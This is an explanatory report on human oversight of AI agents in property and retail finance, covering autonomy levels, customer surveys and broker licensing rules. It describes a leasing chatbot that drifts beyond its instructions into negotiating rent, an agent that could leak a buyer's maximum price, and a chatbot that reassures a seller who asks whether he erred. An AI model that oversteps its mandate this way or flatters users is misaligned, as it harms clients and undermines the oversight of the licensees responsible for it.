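# Human oversight of AI agents in real estate, finance and other client-facing professional services

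## What AI agents do in professional services, and the roles people keep

Estate agencies, banks, brokerages and advice firms act for clients, often with the client's home or savings at stake. Many of these firms now give parts of the work to software built on large language models, a kind of AI that produces text in reply to text. Some of this software only drafts text and answers questions, while some books viewings, files applications or moves money. Human oversight here means that a person directs the software, approves or checks its steps, and can stop or undo them.

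How much oversight an AI system needs depends first on whether it only provides information or also takes action. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a calendar, an email account or a payment system. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) describes the move to agents as a shift from supporting action to taking it. A model that summarises a file leaves the next step to a person, whereas an agent with tools and permissions might update a customer record or start a payment. Sheldon Mills led this review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK. The review is not binding. It makes seven recommendations for the FCA Board to consider (FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, 2026).

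Mills also warns that people use "agentic" loosely, including for older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. A firm buying a product labeled "agentic" will learn more from its list of tools and permissions than from the label.

### One home purchase and one savings switch

A couple hires a brokerage to help them buy a home. Late one evening they ask the firm's chatbot whether a listed flat has parking, and it answers from the listing. When they ask to see the flat, it gives them a phone number. In the morning a member of staff calls the seller's side and arranges a time. People also handle everything after that, from judging the price and sending the offer to chasing the documents and seeing the deal through to completion, when the money and keys change hands. If the chatbot was wrong about the parking, the mistake has no effect until somebody relies on it.

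An AI agent can take the same enquiry much further. It reads both calendars, books a viewing for Thursday at six and sends the confirmations. After the viewing it collects proof of funds, drafts an offer and, if the firm allows, sends it and answers the seller's counter-offer. It then chases missing documents every few days until completion. Almost all of these steps affect someone outside the conversation. The seller stays in on Thursday evening for the viewing. Once the offer is sent, the seller knows something about what the buyers will pay, even if the offer is corrected the next day.

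Switching savings accounts is an ordinary case, since Mills estimates that £300bn sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. A saver who asks a chatbot which accounts pay more than hers gets a list with explanations, but she then applies, proves her identity and transfers the money herself. An AI agent asked to find a better rate can compare the accounts, fill in the application, instruct the transfer and check that the money arrived. With standing permission, it can switch again when rates change. She can easily abandon the switch before the transfer, but afterwards the terms of the new account determine how easily she can get her money back.

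An AI system that acts does not need a more capable model than one that only answers questions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguishes it from the range of things the system can do. For example, a program that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with access to the web and many other tools may stop for approval before every step. A firm that puts an AI agent in front of its clients can therefore control the agent's tools and its autonomy separately. It can withhold a payment tool, or grant the tool and require a person's approval for each use.

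### Agents, licences and the duty to a client

"Agent" has three meanings here, and contracts and sales material mix them. Software engineers use it for an AI agent. People in the property trade use it for a human professional, the estate agent or real estate agent. Lawyers use it for anyone who acts for another person, the principal, and can change that person's legal position, for instance by agreeing a contract in their name. The clearer terms are "AI agent" for the software, "licensee" (in finance, "adviser") for the professional, and "agency" for the legal relation. A licensee may be the legal agent of the buyer or of the seller, and in some US states may help with a deal without being the agent of either. Software cannot be a legal agent because it is not a legal person.

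Governments license professions mainly because clients cannot judge the work. Someone who buys two homes in a lifetime has little basis for telling a sound valuation from a poor one, and may discover a mistake years later or never. Licensed practitioners must pass an entry test and follow rules of conduct or risk losing the right to practise, and the client has someone to complain about. Economists have long objected that licensing also shuts out competitors and raises prices, which bears on how much work the law should reserve for licensees. Legislatures have reached different answers. US states license people who negotiate property sales for others, while England has no such licence for estate agents. A task reserved for licensees is called a licensed activity, and where its boundary lies in a property sale matters a lot once software can perform the task.

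A duty to the client arises separately, from the relationship. A legal agent must follow the client's lawful instructions, take reasonable care, keep confidences and not profit from the position without the client's consent. If buyers tell their broker the most they would pay, for example, the broker must keep that figure from the seller. An AI agent that writes to the seller using the same client file can disclose it in a single email. The brokerage is then responsible for the breach, because the software has no licence that can be revoked and no money to pay damages.

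In finance, a bank that offers a savings account is not usually the saver's agent, though the FCA's Consumer Duty requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Mills holds that firms stay responsible for the services they provide even when they use third-party models or agentic tools.

### The five roles

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the role left to the user, and Mills adapts their five levels to retail finance. The property examples below follow his adaptation.

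| Role of the person | Division of work | Mills's savings example | A matching step in a home purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI supports on demand | Summarises product terms or explains account features | Summarises an inspection report when the buyer asks |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Compares savings products while the user refines the search | Builds a shortlist while the buyer adds and strikes out areas |
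| Consultant | AI leads and the person gives guidance | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences | Plans the viewings and a bidding approach, and asks about moving dates |
| Approver | AI acts and the person signs off key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | Completes an offer and holds it until the buyer and the licensee sign off |
| Observer | AI executes and the person monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review | Books and moves viewings within hours the seller has set, and logs each change |

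A single purchase can involve all five rows. Each human role applies to a step in the work, so the claim that a whole product "has a human in the loop" means very little unless the firm names the step. Mills does not expect every use to move all the way along the spectrum, and he thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous.

Two firms can both report a "consultant" design and mean opposite things about who leads, because the consultant is the person in some schemes and the software in others. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the consultant is a person whom the software consults. Mills follows that usage in his main account, but his executive summary describes a role in which the AI compares and recommends while the human decides. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one with a level called "AI as a consultant", where the software plays a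 substantive part only when a human invokes it.

Feng and colleagues and Mills also define the observer differently. Feng and colleagues give the observer an activity log and an emergency off-switch, but no way to give input or change the agent's course. Mills's observer monitors outcomes inside boundaries set in advance and, within firms, steps in when a system moves outside them. Mills's version leaves the person more control, and it is probably the only one that a regulated firm could defend to its regulator.

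A larger difficulty is that the original scheme has one user, but professional services usually have a client and a licensee. In the viewing example, the seller may be an observer, the licensee may see only the bookings that go wrong, and the buyer may think a person is arranging the viewings. An honest description of the design states the role of each.

Feng and colleagues also propose finding an agent's level by experiment. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it misses a chosen success rate, they add approvals, then consultation, and so on, and the agent's level is the one at which it passes. This measures the least help the agent needs to reach that rate. It doesn't determine how much involvement the client is owed, which depends on the law and on what the client agreed to.

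### How the risk changes along the spectrum

When the person is the operator, Mills sees the main risks in accuracy, evidence and appropriate reliance. For example, an AI summary of a savings account's terms might omit a withdrawal charge. The saver has a fair chance of finding the charge, because she has the terms in front of her and makes the application herself.

As the person becomes a collaborator and then a consultant, the software starts to shape the decision. Mills describes "advice-like influence", over-reliance and weak challenge to the software's output. Even an accurate comparison can steer the reader through what it ranks first or leaves out. For example, buyers who receive a shortlist of eight homes have no reason to ask about a home that was left off it.

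When a person acts as approver, safety depends on permissions and safeguards that someone set beforehand. The approver sees a finished form and a button. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at this level. It is related to automation complacency, the reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. Feng and colleagues also raise the less discussed problem that the agent must recognise which actions are consequential enough to bring to a person, because if it misclassifies one, nobody gets the chance to refuse it.

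The risks of the observer role concern consent, accountability and redress. Suppose a saver is buying a home with her partner. In March she allows an AI agent to keep her savings in whichever insured account pays the most interest. In June, three weeks before completion, it moves the couple's deposit into an account that requires ninety days' notice. The agent made no arithmetical error and stayed within its limits. She consented to the rule, but it is arguable whether she consented to this transfer. Her claim for compensation will depend on the firm's record of her instruction and the warnings she saw. A better mandate (the recorded limits within which an AI agent may act for a client) would have included the date she needed the money.

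Accuracy matters at every stage. A misread withdrawal term is as wrong when the person is an observer as when they are an operator, but fewer people are in a position to notice it before the money moves. Mills derives the sequence by reasoning about who does what, not by counting failures observed at each stage.

He proposes matching controls to risk, with more automation for routine steps that are easy to reverse and stronger controls for actions that are high in value or material to the customer. He lists three controls: approval before action, where a person must authorise a step before it takes effect; supervision while the work runs; and review by exception, where a person sees only the cases flagged by a rule or alarm. Review by exception is adequate for rearranging a viewing but not for sending an offer.

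Feng and colleagues are more cautious about approval than firms tend to be when they cite it as a safeguard. At the approver level, a person signs off consequential actions and the agent makes all other decisions alone, so they think this level suits work with many lower-stakes decisions. For high-stakes work that demands expertise, they favour the operator level. On that view, a licensee who only signs the final recommendation becomes involved in the financial advice too late.

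### How much of this is in use

Most US property professionals who use AI are still operators. In a 2026 technology survey by the National Association of Realtors (NAR), the largest US trade body for the profession, 23% of members said they use AI daily and 25% weekly, while 12% do not use it and have no plans to, according to RISMedia's *AI, New Tech Resetting the Client Experience for the Better* (2026). Among users, 75% write listing descriptions with it and 52% write emails and follow-ups. Fewer than 10% use it for forms or for automating client updates, the tasks where an AI agent would begin to act. The survey probably overstates adoption somewhat, because people who like technology are more likely to answer questions about it. The 2025 edition went online to a random sample of more than 49,000 members and drew 1,241 usable responses, according to Inman's *Artificial intelligence is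 taking the real estate world by storm* (2025).

The trade press reports a higher figure, 82%, for example in Pipitone (2026), *These 2 types of Realtors are emerging in the AI era*. It matches a survey of only 225 NAR members, all self-reporting, in *82% of Real Estate Agents Use AI. The Real Gap Is Confidence*, published in February 2026 by RPR, a data company owned by NAR. Vendors report even higher numbers. Delta Media Group's *Real Estate's AI "Opt-Out" Is Nearly Extinct, New Delta Media Analysis Finds* (2026) puts brokerages with no AI use at 3.9%, based on responses from just over 100 brokerage leaders, and the company sells software to brokerages. CYPHER Learning's *4 in 5 Real Estate Agents Believe AI Could Force Them to Change Careers* (2026) reports that 88% of independent agents have sent clients AI-written material without editing it. CYPHER sells training, so the figure may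 be inflated, but even half that rate would mean that many real estate agents are not checking the material they send.

For finance, Mills cites a 2026 survey in which 81% of firms were adopting AI and more than half were piloting or deploying agentic AI. The figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 firms, 203 of them fintechs, between October 2025 and January 2026. The agentic share was 52%, with 29% piloting and 23% at a more mature stage. It was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%). Participation was voluntary and firms assessed themselves, and the researchers caution that firms more engaged in AI may have been more likely to reply. Counting AI of any kind, 252 firms were at least piloting it in customer support, compared with 93 in professional financial advice.

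Mills adds that most agentic deployment "remains limited in scope and subject to human oversight". He cites a Bank of England and FCA survey from November 2024, but by his own account agentic AI was effectively absent from such surveys two years ago. His statement is best read as the judgement of a well-placed reviewer who drew on 140 written submissions. The Cambridge adoption figures support "limited", since a large share of firms are still piloting, but they do not measure how closely people supervise the agents. The evidence for "subject to human oversight" is his word and the fact that 55% of firms in the Cambridge survey named loss of human oversight, together with the forgetting of manual skills, among their main risks.

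## Which steps customers want a person to handle

Surveys from 2026 suggest that customers are more willing to let AI search and compare than act for them. Estimates of the share who would let AI run a home purchase, or manage part of their finances without asking each time, range from 20% to 53%. The estimates vary largely because the pollsters asked different groups of people and worded the question differently.

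### What home buyers say

The highest figure comes from *More Than Half of Buyers Comfortable With AI-Driven Homebuying* (2026), by the US mortgage lender Veterans United. In March, a research firm surveyed 400 people for the lender, all of whom intended to buy a home within three years, and 53% said they would be comfortable buying one without direct human involvement. Only 25% would be very comfortable. That 25% is probably part of the 53%, as Real Estate News (2026) reads it, though it could be mistaken for a separate finding about the closing (the US term for completion).

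The sample also over-represents veterans, who were keener on AI than civilians on every major question. For example, 77% of veterans trusted mortgage information from AI tools, compared with 59% of civilians. The overall figure was 68%, halfway between the two, which implies that veterans made up about half the sample. That is far more than their share of American home buyers, so 53% is probably too high for buyers in general.

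A larger survey found less enthusiasm. *37% of Americans Would Let AI Buy a Home* (2026) reports on an online survey of 2,001 US adults, which a polling firm ran in July for LendingTree, a loan comparison website. The firm used quotas to match the population but did not sample at random. Of those surveyed, 72% would use AI for at least one task in buying or selling a home. The most popular tasks were searching for homes within a budget (35%) and estimating a home's value (28%). LendingTree describes the 35% once as a share of all Americans and once as a share of those who would use AI at all. If the second description is right, the figure is about a quarter of the public. For a whole purchase with minimal human involvement, 37% were willing to use AI and 41% were not.

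LendingTree also asked what people would trust most when deciding how much to offer. A real estate agent came first with 25% and the buyer's own research second with 23%, both ahead of AI. Many buyers seem to want to decide on a price themselves.

For *AI in housing* (2026), Cotality, which sells property data, surveyed recent and prospective buyers in the US, Canada, the UK and Australia in January and February, but the report gives no sample size. Respondents preferred a human most strongly for legal help, where at least 59% of every generation trusted a person more than AI. Buyers were divided on automated valuations, which 62% would accept in Canada, 52% in the US, 46% in the UK and 40% in Australia. Among prospective buyers in the US, trust in AI tools for finding a home fell from 30% in 2025 to 16% in 2026. A drop that steep may partly reflect a change in who answered, but it still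 counts against the assumption that buyers trust the tools more as they become familiar with them.

Cotality's respondents also judged software more harshly than human agents. After a significant error in a listing, 70% would trust an AI-assisted website less, while 60% would trust a human agent less. 44% said they would pay extra for a human expert to check AI's housing decisions.

### How willingness falls as AI takes control

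The best evidence on delegation comes from finance. For the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK consumers online in April 2026, with quotas for age, gender, region and other characteristics. Each person read about one of five services: moving money between accounts, switching products, managing insurance, borrowing, or saving and investing. Everyone saw three versions of their service in the same order. In the first, AI recommends and the customer acts. In the second, AI can act but asks permission each time. In the third, AI acts alone under rules the customer has set and notifies the customer afterwards.

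| Service | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All services | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages are the shares of people who would definitely or probably use the service. Letting AI act lowers that share by six points overall if it asks permission first, and by another ten if it doesn't. A firm designing such a service would therefore keep most of the demand by keeping the approval step. The fixed order of the versions may exaggerate the decline, because people judged each one against a milder version they had just read.

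The type of service matters about as much as the degree of control. More people would let AI manage their insurance on its own (24%) than would let it move money between their own accounts, even if they had to approve each transfer (21%).

People's expectations about mistakes changed along with their willingness to use AI. When AI only recommends, the share who thought it would make mistakes less likely was 20 points larger than the share who thought it would make them more likely. When it acts alone, the share expecting more mistakes was 13 points larger. Yonder also estimated which expected benefits best predicted willingness to use each version. Saving time ranked first for the two less autonomous versions but seventh of eight for AI that acts alone, where less stress, fewer mistakes and protection from fraud ranked highest. The eight benefits had fairly similar weights, so the ranking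 is only a rough guide, but it suggests that convenience is the wrong argument for selling autonomous services.

Mills, whose review used this survey, concludes that trust, control and access must be right before consumers adopt AI agents in finance. The survey directly supports the first two. Asked what would make them more likely to use AI for their money, 32% of people chose clear rules protecting them if something went wrong, 30% chose a proven record of accuracy, and 22% chose being able to opt out or speak to a human easily at any point. EU data-protection law already makes that last option a right for some automated decisions. For 24%, none of the suggested changes would help.

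### Why the figures differ

The surveys measure different things. LendingTree's 72% includes anyone who would use AI for just one task, even looking up a down-payment programme, while its 37% is for an entire purchase. The FCA's 20% is for repeated actions within limits, most of them smaller than buying a home. The samples also differ, because Veterans United questioned people planning to buy, whereas the FCA drew its sample from almost the whole adult public.

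All of these answers are also hypothetical, since nobody had to hand over a deposit. Strong answers are probably a better guide to what people would do, and they are much rarer. Counting only strong answers lowers the Veterans United figure from 53% to 25%. In the FCA survey, 20% would use AI that acts alone, but only 4% would definitely use it.

Sponsors have an interest in the result, which shows mostly in the number they choose for the headline. Veterans United led with the 53%. Cotality, which sells verified data, concluded that buyers will pay for verification. The FCA has nothing to sell, but its result was later described less precisely. It announced that a fifth of people were "likely to use" AI that acts within pre-set goals, which is close to the question. Mills writes that one in five are open to AI "making decisions for them", which omits the limits and notifications that respondents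 had read about. The press also changes the wording of results. Dwell's *Is AI Replacing Realtors?* reports LendingTree's 72% as people "comfortable" using AI, though LendingTree counted people who said they would use it.

### What customers do

Far fewer people have used AI for housing than say they would. In LendingTree's survey, 15% had used an AI tool for housing in the past year. Bank of America found a similar share, one in five prospective buyers and current homeowners, according to RISMedia. The most common request was for an estimate of affordability, mortgage payments or closing costs.

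According to NAR's 2025 figures, 88% of US buyers and 91% of sellers used a licensee, and the sellers' share matched the record high. These figures predate the 2026 surveys, so they cannot show whether people who now say they would do without a licensee will actually do so. People may also hire a licensee out of habit. Buyers can use both, researching with a chatbot and then calling a licensee.

Most UK customers who used AI while shopping for a financial product checked its advice, but few did so with a person. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% compared the advice with other information, while only 13% to 21% spoke to a real person at a financial firm. Between 14% and 25% followed the AI's suggestion. These figures come from 630 people spread over several products, so small differences between products mean little.

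### A home sold with chatbots

A home sale in March 2026 shows where people were still needed. A New York Times technology journalist sold his three-bedroom house in New York's Hudson Valley without hiring a real estate agent, according to his account in The Indian Express. He and his wife chose the price themselves, about $550,000, after several real estate agents they interviewed mostly agreed with the figure. A chatbot then wrote the listing, suggested photographers, advised on staging and explained the terms in the forms. He paid a service called Homecoin $200 to put the listing in the database that real estate agents use.

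The journalist pasted each viewing request into the chatbot and sent back its reply. Nearly 20 viewings were booked for the first weekend, and three offers followed, all above the asking price. The chatbot compared them and recommended the most certain one over a slightly higher bid, and the couple agreed. The journalist then thought of asking the buyers to pay their own licensee's 2% commission. The chatbot supported the idea, and the buyers accepted almost at once, which saved him more than $12,000.

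The chatbot's one major error concerned the same commission. Earlier, when he complained about having to pay the buyer's licensee, it told him to state in the listing that he was offering 0%. A 2024 legal settlement forbids this, and he could have been fined. He caught the mistake only because Homecoin had already warned its customers about it. A seller relying on the chatbot alone would probably have published the offer, because nothing about the answer looked wrong.

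The software also encouraged the seller when he worried that he had priced the house too low, telling him he had stumbled on an "accidental strategy" for attracting several bids. That may have been true, but a seller who asks whether he has made a mistake needs someone who is willing to tell him if he has.

He hired a lawyer for the closing. According to Fortune (2026), even the buyers who rely most on AI still want a human at this stage, when licensees coordinate with attorneys, inspectors, loan officers and insurers. Licensees also represented buyers in the sale, so the experiment removed one professional from a transaction that still had several.

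The seller got $605,000 for the house and estimates that he gained more than $90,000. About $36,000 of that is fees he did not pay. The rest is the amount by which the sale price exceeded his asking price, and little of that was due to the chatbot because three bidders were competing. He calculates that a licensed agent would have had to sell the house for $643,000 to leave him with the same cash, but nobody can say whether one would have. He acknowledges that he is an expert on AI and that he sold in a thriving market with no special circumstances.

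All three bidders had also waived the inspection. Another chatbot-assisted deal in the region failed at that stage. Dwell reports that two buyers without licensees sent a New York seller nearly identical offers, each about 5% below the asking price. The seller's licensee asked ChatGPT for an offer on the same property and got much the same text and price. The seller accepted one of the offers, but the buyer withdrew after the inspection found fairly routine problems, losing the $1,000 the inspection cost. The licensee believes that a professional on the buyer's side could have explained or renegotiated the problems. She has an obvious interest in thinking so, but her account is plausible because a buyer reading an alarming report needs to know which defects are ordinary.

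### A bank that kept its call staff

Firms can also misjudge how much customer work their staff will still need to handle. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised to the staff and acknowledged that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant.

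The dispute was over workload and jobs, so the case provides little evidence of whether callers liked the bot. But a firm planning similar cuts should first count the calls that still reach a person, over a period long enough to include busy weeks.

### Preferences by step

The surveys cover some steps of a transaction much better than others. None included a question about who should book a viewing, negotiate or handle a complaint, so the entries for those steps are based on answers to the most closely related question.

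| Step | Nearest evidence | What customers seem to want |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The most popular AI task for LendingTree (35%), but only 16% of prospective US buyers trust AI to find a home (Cotality) | AI to search, with results they can check |
| Booking | No survey figure; the New York seller let a chatbot write his replies | Unknown, though an error is usually cheap to correct |
| Valuation | 40% to 62% would accept an automated valuation, depending on the country (Cotality) | Divided |
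| Negotiation | For the offer price, a real estate agent (25%) and own research (23%) beat AI (LendingTree) | A person to settle the price, often the buyer |
| Signing | 25% very comfortable completing a purchase without a person (Veterans United); at least 59% of each generation trust a person more for legal help (Cotality) | A person |
| Complaint | 59% highly concerned that AI could leave them unable to discuss their needs with a real person (FCA) | Clear protection and a person they can reach |

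## Which steps in a property deal need a licensed person

Licensing law reserves some steps in a property deal for licensees, even if customers would let software do them. In California, which has about 434,000 real estate licensees, the main official text on AI is *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate*, an advisory the state's Department of Real Estate issued in March 2026.

The Department starts from three principles that AI does not change. Only people and corporations with a licence may perform licensed activities. Brokers, who hold the senior licence and are responsible for the salespeople under them, must reasonably supervise the work of the brokerage. Brokers and their salespeople also owe clients fiduciary duties, meaning they must put the client's interests ahead of their own.

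The duty to supervise has the widest effect on AI agents because the Department applies it to a broker's tools as well as their staff. If AI software gives a consumer wrong information or sends an improper message, the Department holds the licensee and the broker responsible, not the vendor.

The Department also warns that using AI for licensed activity "may be equivalent" to asking an unlicensed assistant to do it, which is illegal in California. It tells licensees to treat AI as a support tool and to review and approve its output before relying on it in a transaction or sending it to a consumer.

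### Sorting the tasks

Firms can start from the comparison because Californian brokers already have to divide their work between licensees and assistants. The California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate Law, Subdivided Lands Law and Vacation Ownership and Time-Share Act* (2026) contains the current statute, which defines a broker as a person who does any of the listed acts for someone else in return for payment. For sales, the list includes offering to sell or buy, soliciting buyers or sellers, obtaining listings and negotiating. For rentals, it includes offering to rent, soliciting tenants and collecting rent.

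California's licensing rule covers work done "for someone else", so a Californian who used a chatbot to sell his own house, as the New York journalist did, would not need a licence. A brokerage that ran the same chatbot for a paying client would be doing a broker's work.

The statute is too general for everyday tasks, so the Department publishes a guide to what unlicensed assistants may do. The middle column below follows a summary of that guide in firsttuesday Journal, which publishes educational material for Californian licensees. The last column applies the same division to software, which is an inference, not a Department ruling.

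| Step | What an unlicensed assistant may do | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stating published facts | Hand out material that a licensee prepared or reviewed | Quote the approved listing word for word |
| Booking a viewing | Schedule it with the licensee's permission | Book within hours that the licensee and seller have set |
| Drafting an advert or a comparison of recent sales | Prepare it for the licensee | Draft it and hold it for review |
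| Discussing price or condition | Nothing | Pass the conversation to a licensee |
| Negotiating | Nothing | Draft a reply that a licensee decides on and sends |
| Signing | Deliver documents without discussing them | Send documents and reminders, and pass on any question |

The guide is fairly strict even about published facts. Assistants may communicate with the public for most purposes, but not to discuss a specific property, and a buyer who asks whether a flat has parking is asking about a specific property. If the AI agent repeats the approved listing ("one covered space"), it is acting much like an assistant handing out a leaflet. But if it adds that the space would fit a van, it has made a claim that no licensee reviewed.

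The Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Unlicensed Assistants Guidelines* let assistants schedule showings and answer questions by quoting directly from published material. This rule would be simple to apply to software. Because language models tend to paraphrase, a firm would have the software insert the listing's own text into the reply.

The asking price is harder to classify because it is both a published fact and a price. A reader asked firsttuesday Journal whether a transaction coordinator, an assistant who manages the paperwork of a sale, could answer price questions from a script the licensee had approved, and the editors said no. Applied to AI, their answer would stop a chatbot from repeating a price shown on the same web page, which is hard to defend. It makes more sense to distinguish between repeating the published price and discussing whether it is fair or likely to change.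 A cautious firm can avoid the problem by having the chatbot link to the listing.

Booking a viewing is the clearest case for automation because it isn't on the statute's list of broker's acts and the guide allows it. The risk is that a buyer arranging a time may well ask why the owners are moving and whether they are in a hurry, and an AI agent with access to the client file might tell her.

According to the guide, assistants may also make cold calls for a broker, although the statute lists soliciting buyers and sellers among a broker's acts. An AI agent that contacts homeowners is therefore closer to doing licensed work than one that books viewings. Its first message must include the licensee's name and licence number and identify the responsible broker. The homeowner will most likely reply by asking what the house is worth, and a licensee has to take over at that point.

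Under the guide, an assistant can assemble a comparison of recent sales but cannot discuss a property's price. An AI agent could do the same preparation, and the licensee would then evaluate the comparison and present it. The software can also send the contract and remind the parties to sign, but it should refer any question about what a clause means to the licensee. The licensee should refer some of those questions to a lawyer, because a licensee who gives legal advice beyond the scope of the licence may be practising law unlawfully.

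### A leasing chatbot that drifts from facts into terms

A hypothetical case in firsttuesday Journal shows how an AI system can start doing licensed work without anyone deciding that it should. A broker who manages rental properties puts a chatbot on the firm's website, with fairly vague instructions to give facts about the properties and book appointments. The broker later discovers that it has also been discussing rents, terms and conditions. The broker never told it to do this, but did not supervise it closely enough to find out sooner. The journal concludes that the broker is liable for letting an "unlicensed assistant" do licensed work.

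Suppose a woman looking for a flat asks a chatbot whether the building takes dogs, and it quotes the listing. She books a viewing, then asks about the rent, and the chatbot tells her it is $2,400 a month. When she asks whether the owner would accept $2,250 for a two-year lease, it replies that the owner is often flexible on longer leases. Each question follows naturally from the one before, and an instruction to "give facts" does not specify where the software should stop. The last answer is part of a negotiation, and it costs the owner money because the woman now has little reason to offer $2,400.

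The question about the rent is harder than the journal suggests. Under California's statute, a firm retained to manage a residential apartment building or complex may let unlicensed employees give out rents and other lease terms from a schedule it has supplied. The employees must work under a broker employed by the firm or a qualifying salesperson. Such an employee could lawfully have told her that the rent was $2,400.

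It is unclear whether a chatbot may do the same, because it is not an employee. But if the Department compares chatbots to assistants for forbidden tasks, a firm can fairly ask it to do so for permitted ones too. The exemption would not cover the $2,250 question, because no schedule shows whether an owner is willing to bargain.

A better instruction would list the facts the chatbot may give, such as the pet policy, the floor area and the parking, and the document each one comes from. If the firm qualifies for the exemption and its lawyer agrees, the list could include the scheduled rent. The chatbot would refer any other questions about money, lease length or exceptions to the rules to a licensee. The broker should also read transcripts in the first weeks, because the journal's broker found out only after the chatbot had been in use for some time.

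### The Realtors' policy template

Brokerages that want a ready-made policy can adapt the National Association of Realtors' *AI Use Policy Template*. A person must review AI-generated content before the brokerage does any of five things with it:

- publishes it in a listing
- sends it to a client or consumer
- uses it in marketing or advertising
- includes it in transaction documents or disclosures
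- uses it in a valuation or a comparison of recent sales

Separate rules for chatbots say they must escalate to a licensee when a conversation turns to a specific transaction, pricing, negotiation or contracts. They may not give legal advice, financial advice or a valuation of a specific property. Under these rules, the leasing chatbot should have handed the woman over to a licensee when she asked about the rent, one question before California's exemption would require an employee to do so.

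The template requires humans to supervise AI agents' high-impact decisions, such as client communications, transaction documents and pricing recommendations. It prohibits "fully autonomous execution without human review". An AI agent also may not perform licensed activities, or create or imply an agency relationship on the brokerage's behalf, as a chatbot would if it told a buyer "we'll represent you on this one".

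These rules conflict when a chatbot answers in real time. The template has a section on how chatbots should behave, but a chatbot cannot reply immediately if a person must first review everything sent to consumers. Bookings have the same problem, because the template's glossary gives automatic scheduling of showings as an example of agentic AI, but a confirmation email is also content sent to a consumer. California's advisory has a similar conflict. The Department lists chatbots among common uses of AI, then tells licensees to review output before using it with clients.

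The sensible way to reconcile the rules is for a licensee to approve the content in advance. For a confirmation, the licensee approves the wording and the software fills in only the address and time. The licensee can also approve a set of answers about each listing. This does not work for free conversation, because nobody can know beforehand what the model will write. A brokerage that adopts the template should state which messages count as reviewed in this way, or its staff will immediately break the policy. Many may break it anyway, if the survey finding that most independent real estate agents have sent clients unedited AI text is roughly accurate.

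The National Association of Realtors says it neither requires nor suggests that anyone adopt the template, and warns that nobody may rely on it as legal advice or as protection against liability. If a brokerage does adopt it, the policy applies to independent contractors as well as employees. Sending clients AI content without review is a moderate infraction, typically punished with a formal warning and a temporary loss of access to AI tools.

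The National Association of Realtors reports that its chief data officer, David Conroy, gave a warning about AI agents at its 2026 legislative meetings. He said that if a brokerage automates a workflow that includes a step requiring a license, the software could complete that step without waiting for a licensee. He advised brokers to issue a basic policy soon and improve it later. That is reasonable advice for rules about staff, but a written policy will not stop an automated workflow. To keep an AI agent from sending a counter-offer, the firm has to withhold the agent's permission to send one.

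### How other regulators and professional bodies compare

The Mississippi Real Estate Commission's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Real Estate Licensees* (June 2026) is milder than California's advisory. The Commission states that its guidelines are not rules. It holds the licensee accountable for any error, reminds principal brokers that they must supervise their salespeople's work in every circumstance, and recommends an AI policy. It also advises licensees to get clients' consent to the use of AI, which they can do in the brokerage agreement.

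The Commission warns that Mississippi licensees who rely too heavily on AI in pricing discussions and negotiations could face negligence claims. In California, the Department may also treat negotiation by AI as unlicensed work, even if the client got a good price.

New Zealand's regulator, the Real Estate Authority, takes a position close to Mississippi's in its *Generative AI guidance*. An error by an AI tool is no defence to a breach of a licensee's professional obligations, and agencies and supervisors may be held responsible for their staff. The guidance lists booking appointments and answering frequently asked questions among existing uses, without objecting to either. Licensees must make sure that consumers receive certain official guides with their contracts, and they remain responsible if they relied on an AI tool to send a guide and it never arrived.

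The guidance is undated but still mentions Google Bard, a chatbot that Google renamed in early 2024, so it was probably written with drafting tools in mind more than AI agents. It does not mention software that negotiates, but that omission does not mean such software is permitted.

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) is a binding standard for surveyors, who value and inspect property. It took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies to members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) and the firms it regulates worldwide. Unlike Californian law, it does not reserve tasks for licensed people, but RICS takes it into account in disciplinary proceedings. Local law takes precedence where it conflicts with the standard.

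The standard applies to AI output that has a material impact on a surveying service, such as a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report. A named and suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise a written decision about the output's reliability and accept responsibility for using the output. The decision must cover the assumptions made, each concern and the reason for it, whether anything could lessen the concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. If the output is not fit for its purpose, the firm must tell the client in writing.

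This defines review better than the American texts do, because it is difficult to write down concerns about a valuation without having read it. The California Department of Real Estate tells licensees to keep records of how they reviewed AI output but does not specify what a record should contain, so a licensee could comply by ticking a box.

Such a record takes time, and Pullinger and Rowlands make an exception for automated or high-volume work, where they consider examining each output generally unnecessary and disproportionate. Firms must instead check random samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output. The standard gives no sample size, so firms could make only token checks. If a chatbot strays into lease terms in one conversation out of a hundred, a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Sampling also comes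 too late to stop an offer that has already reached the seller.

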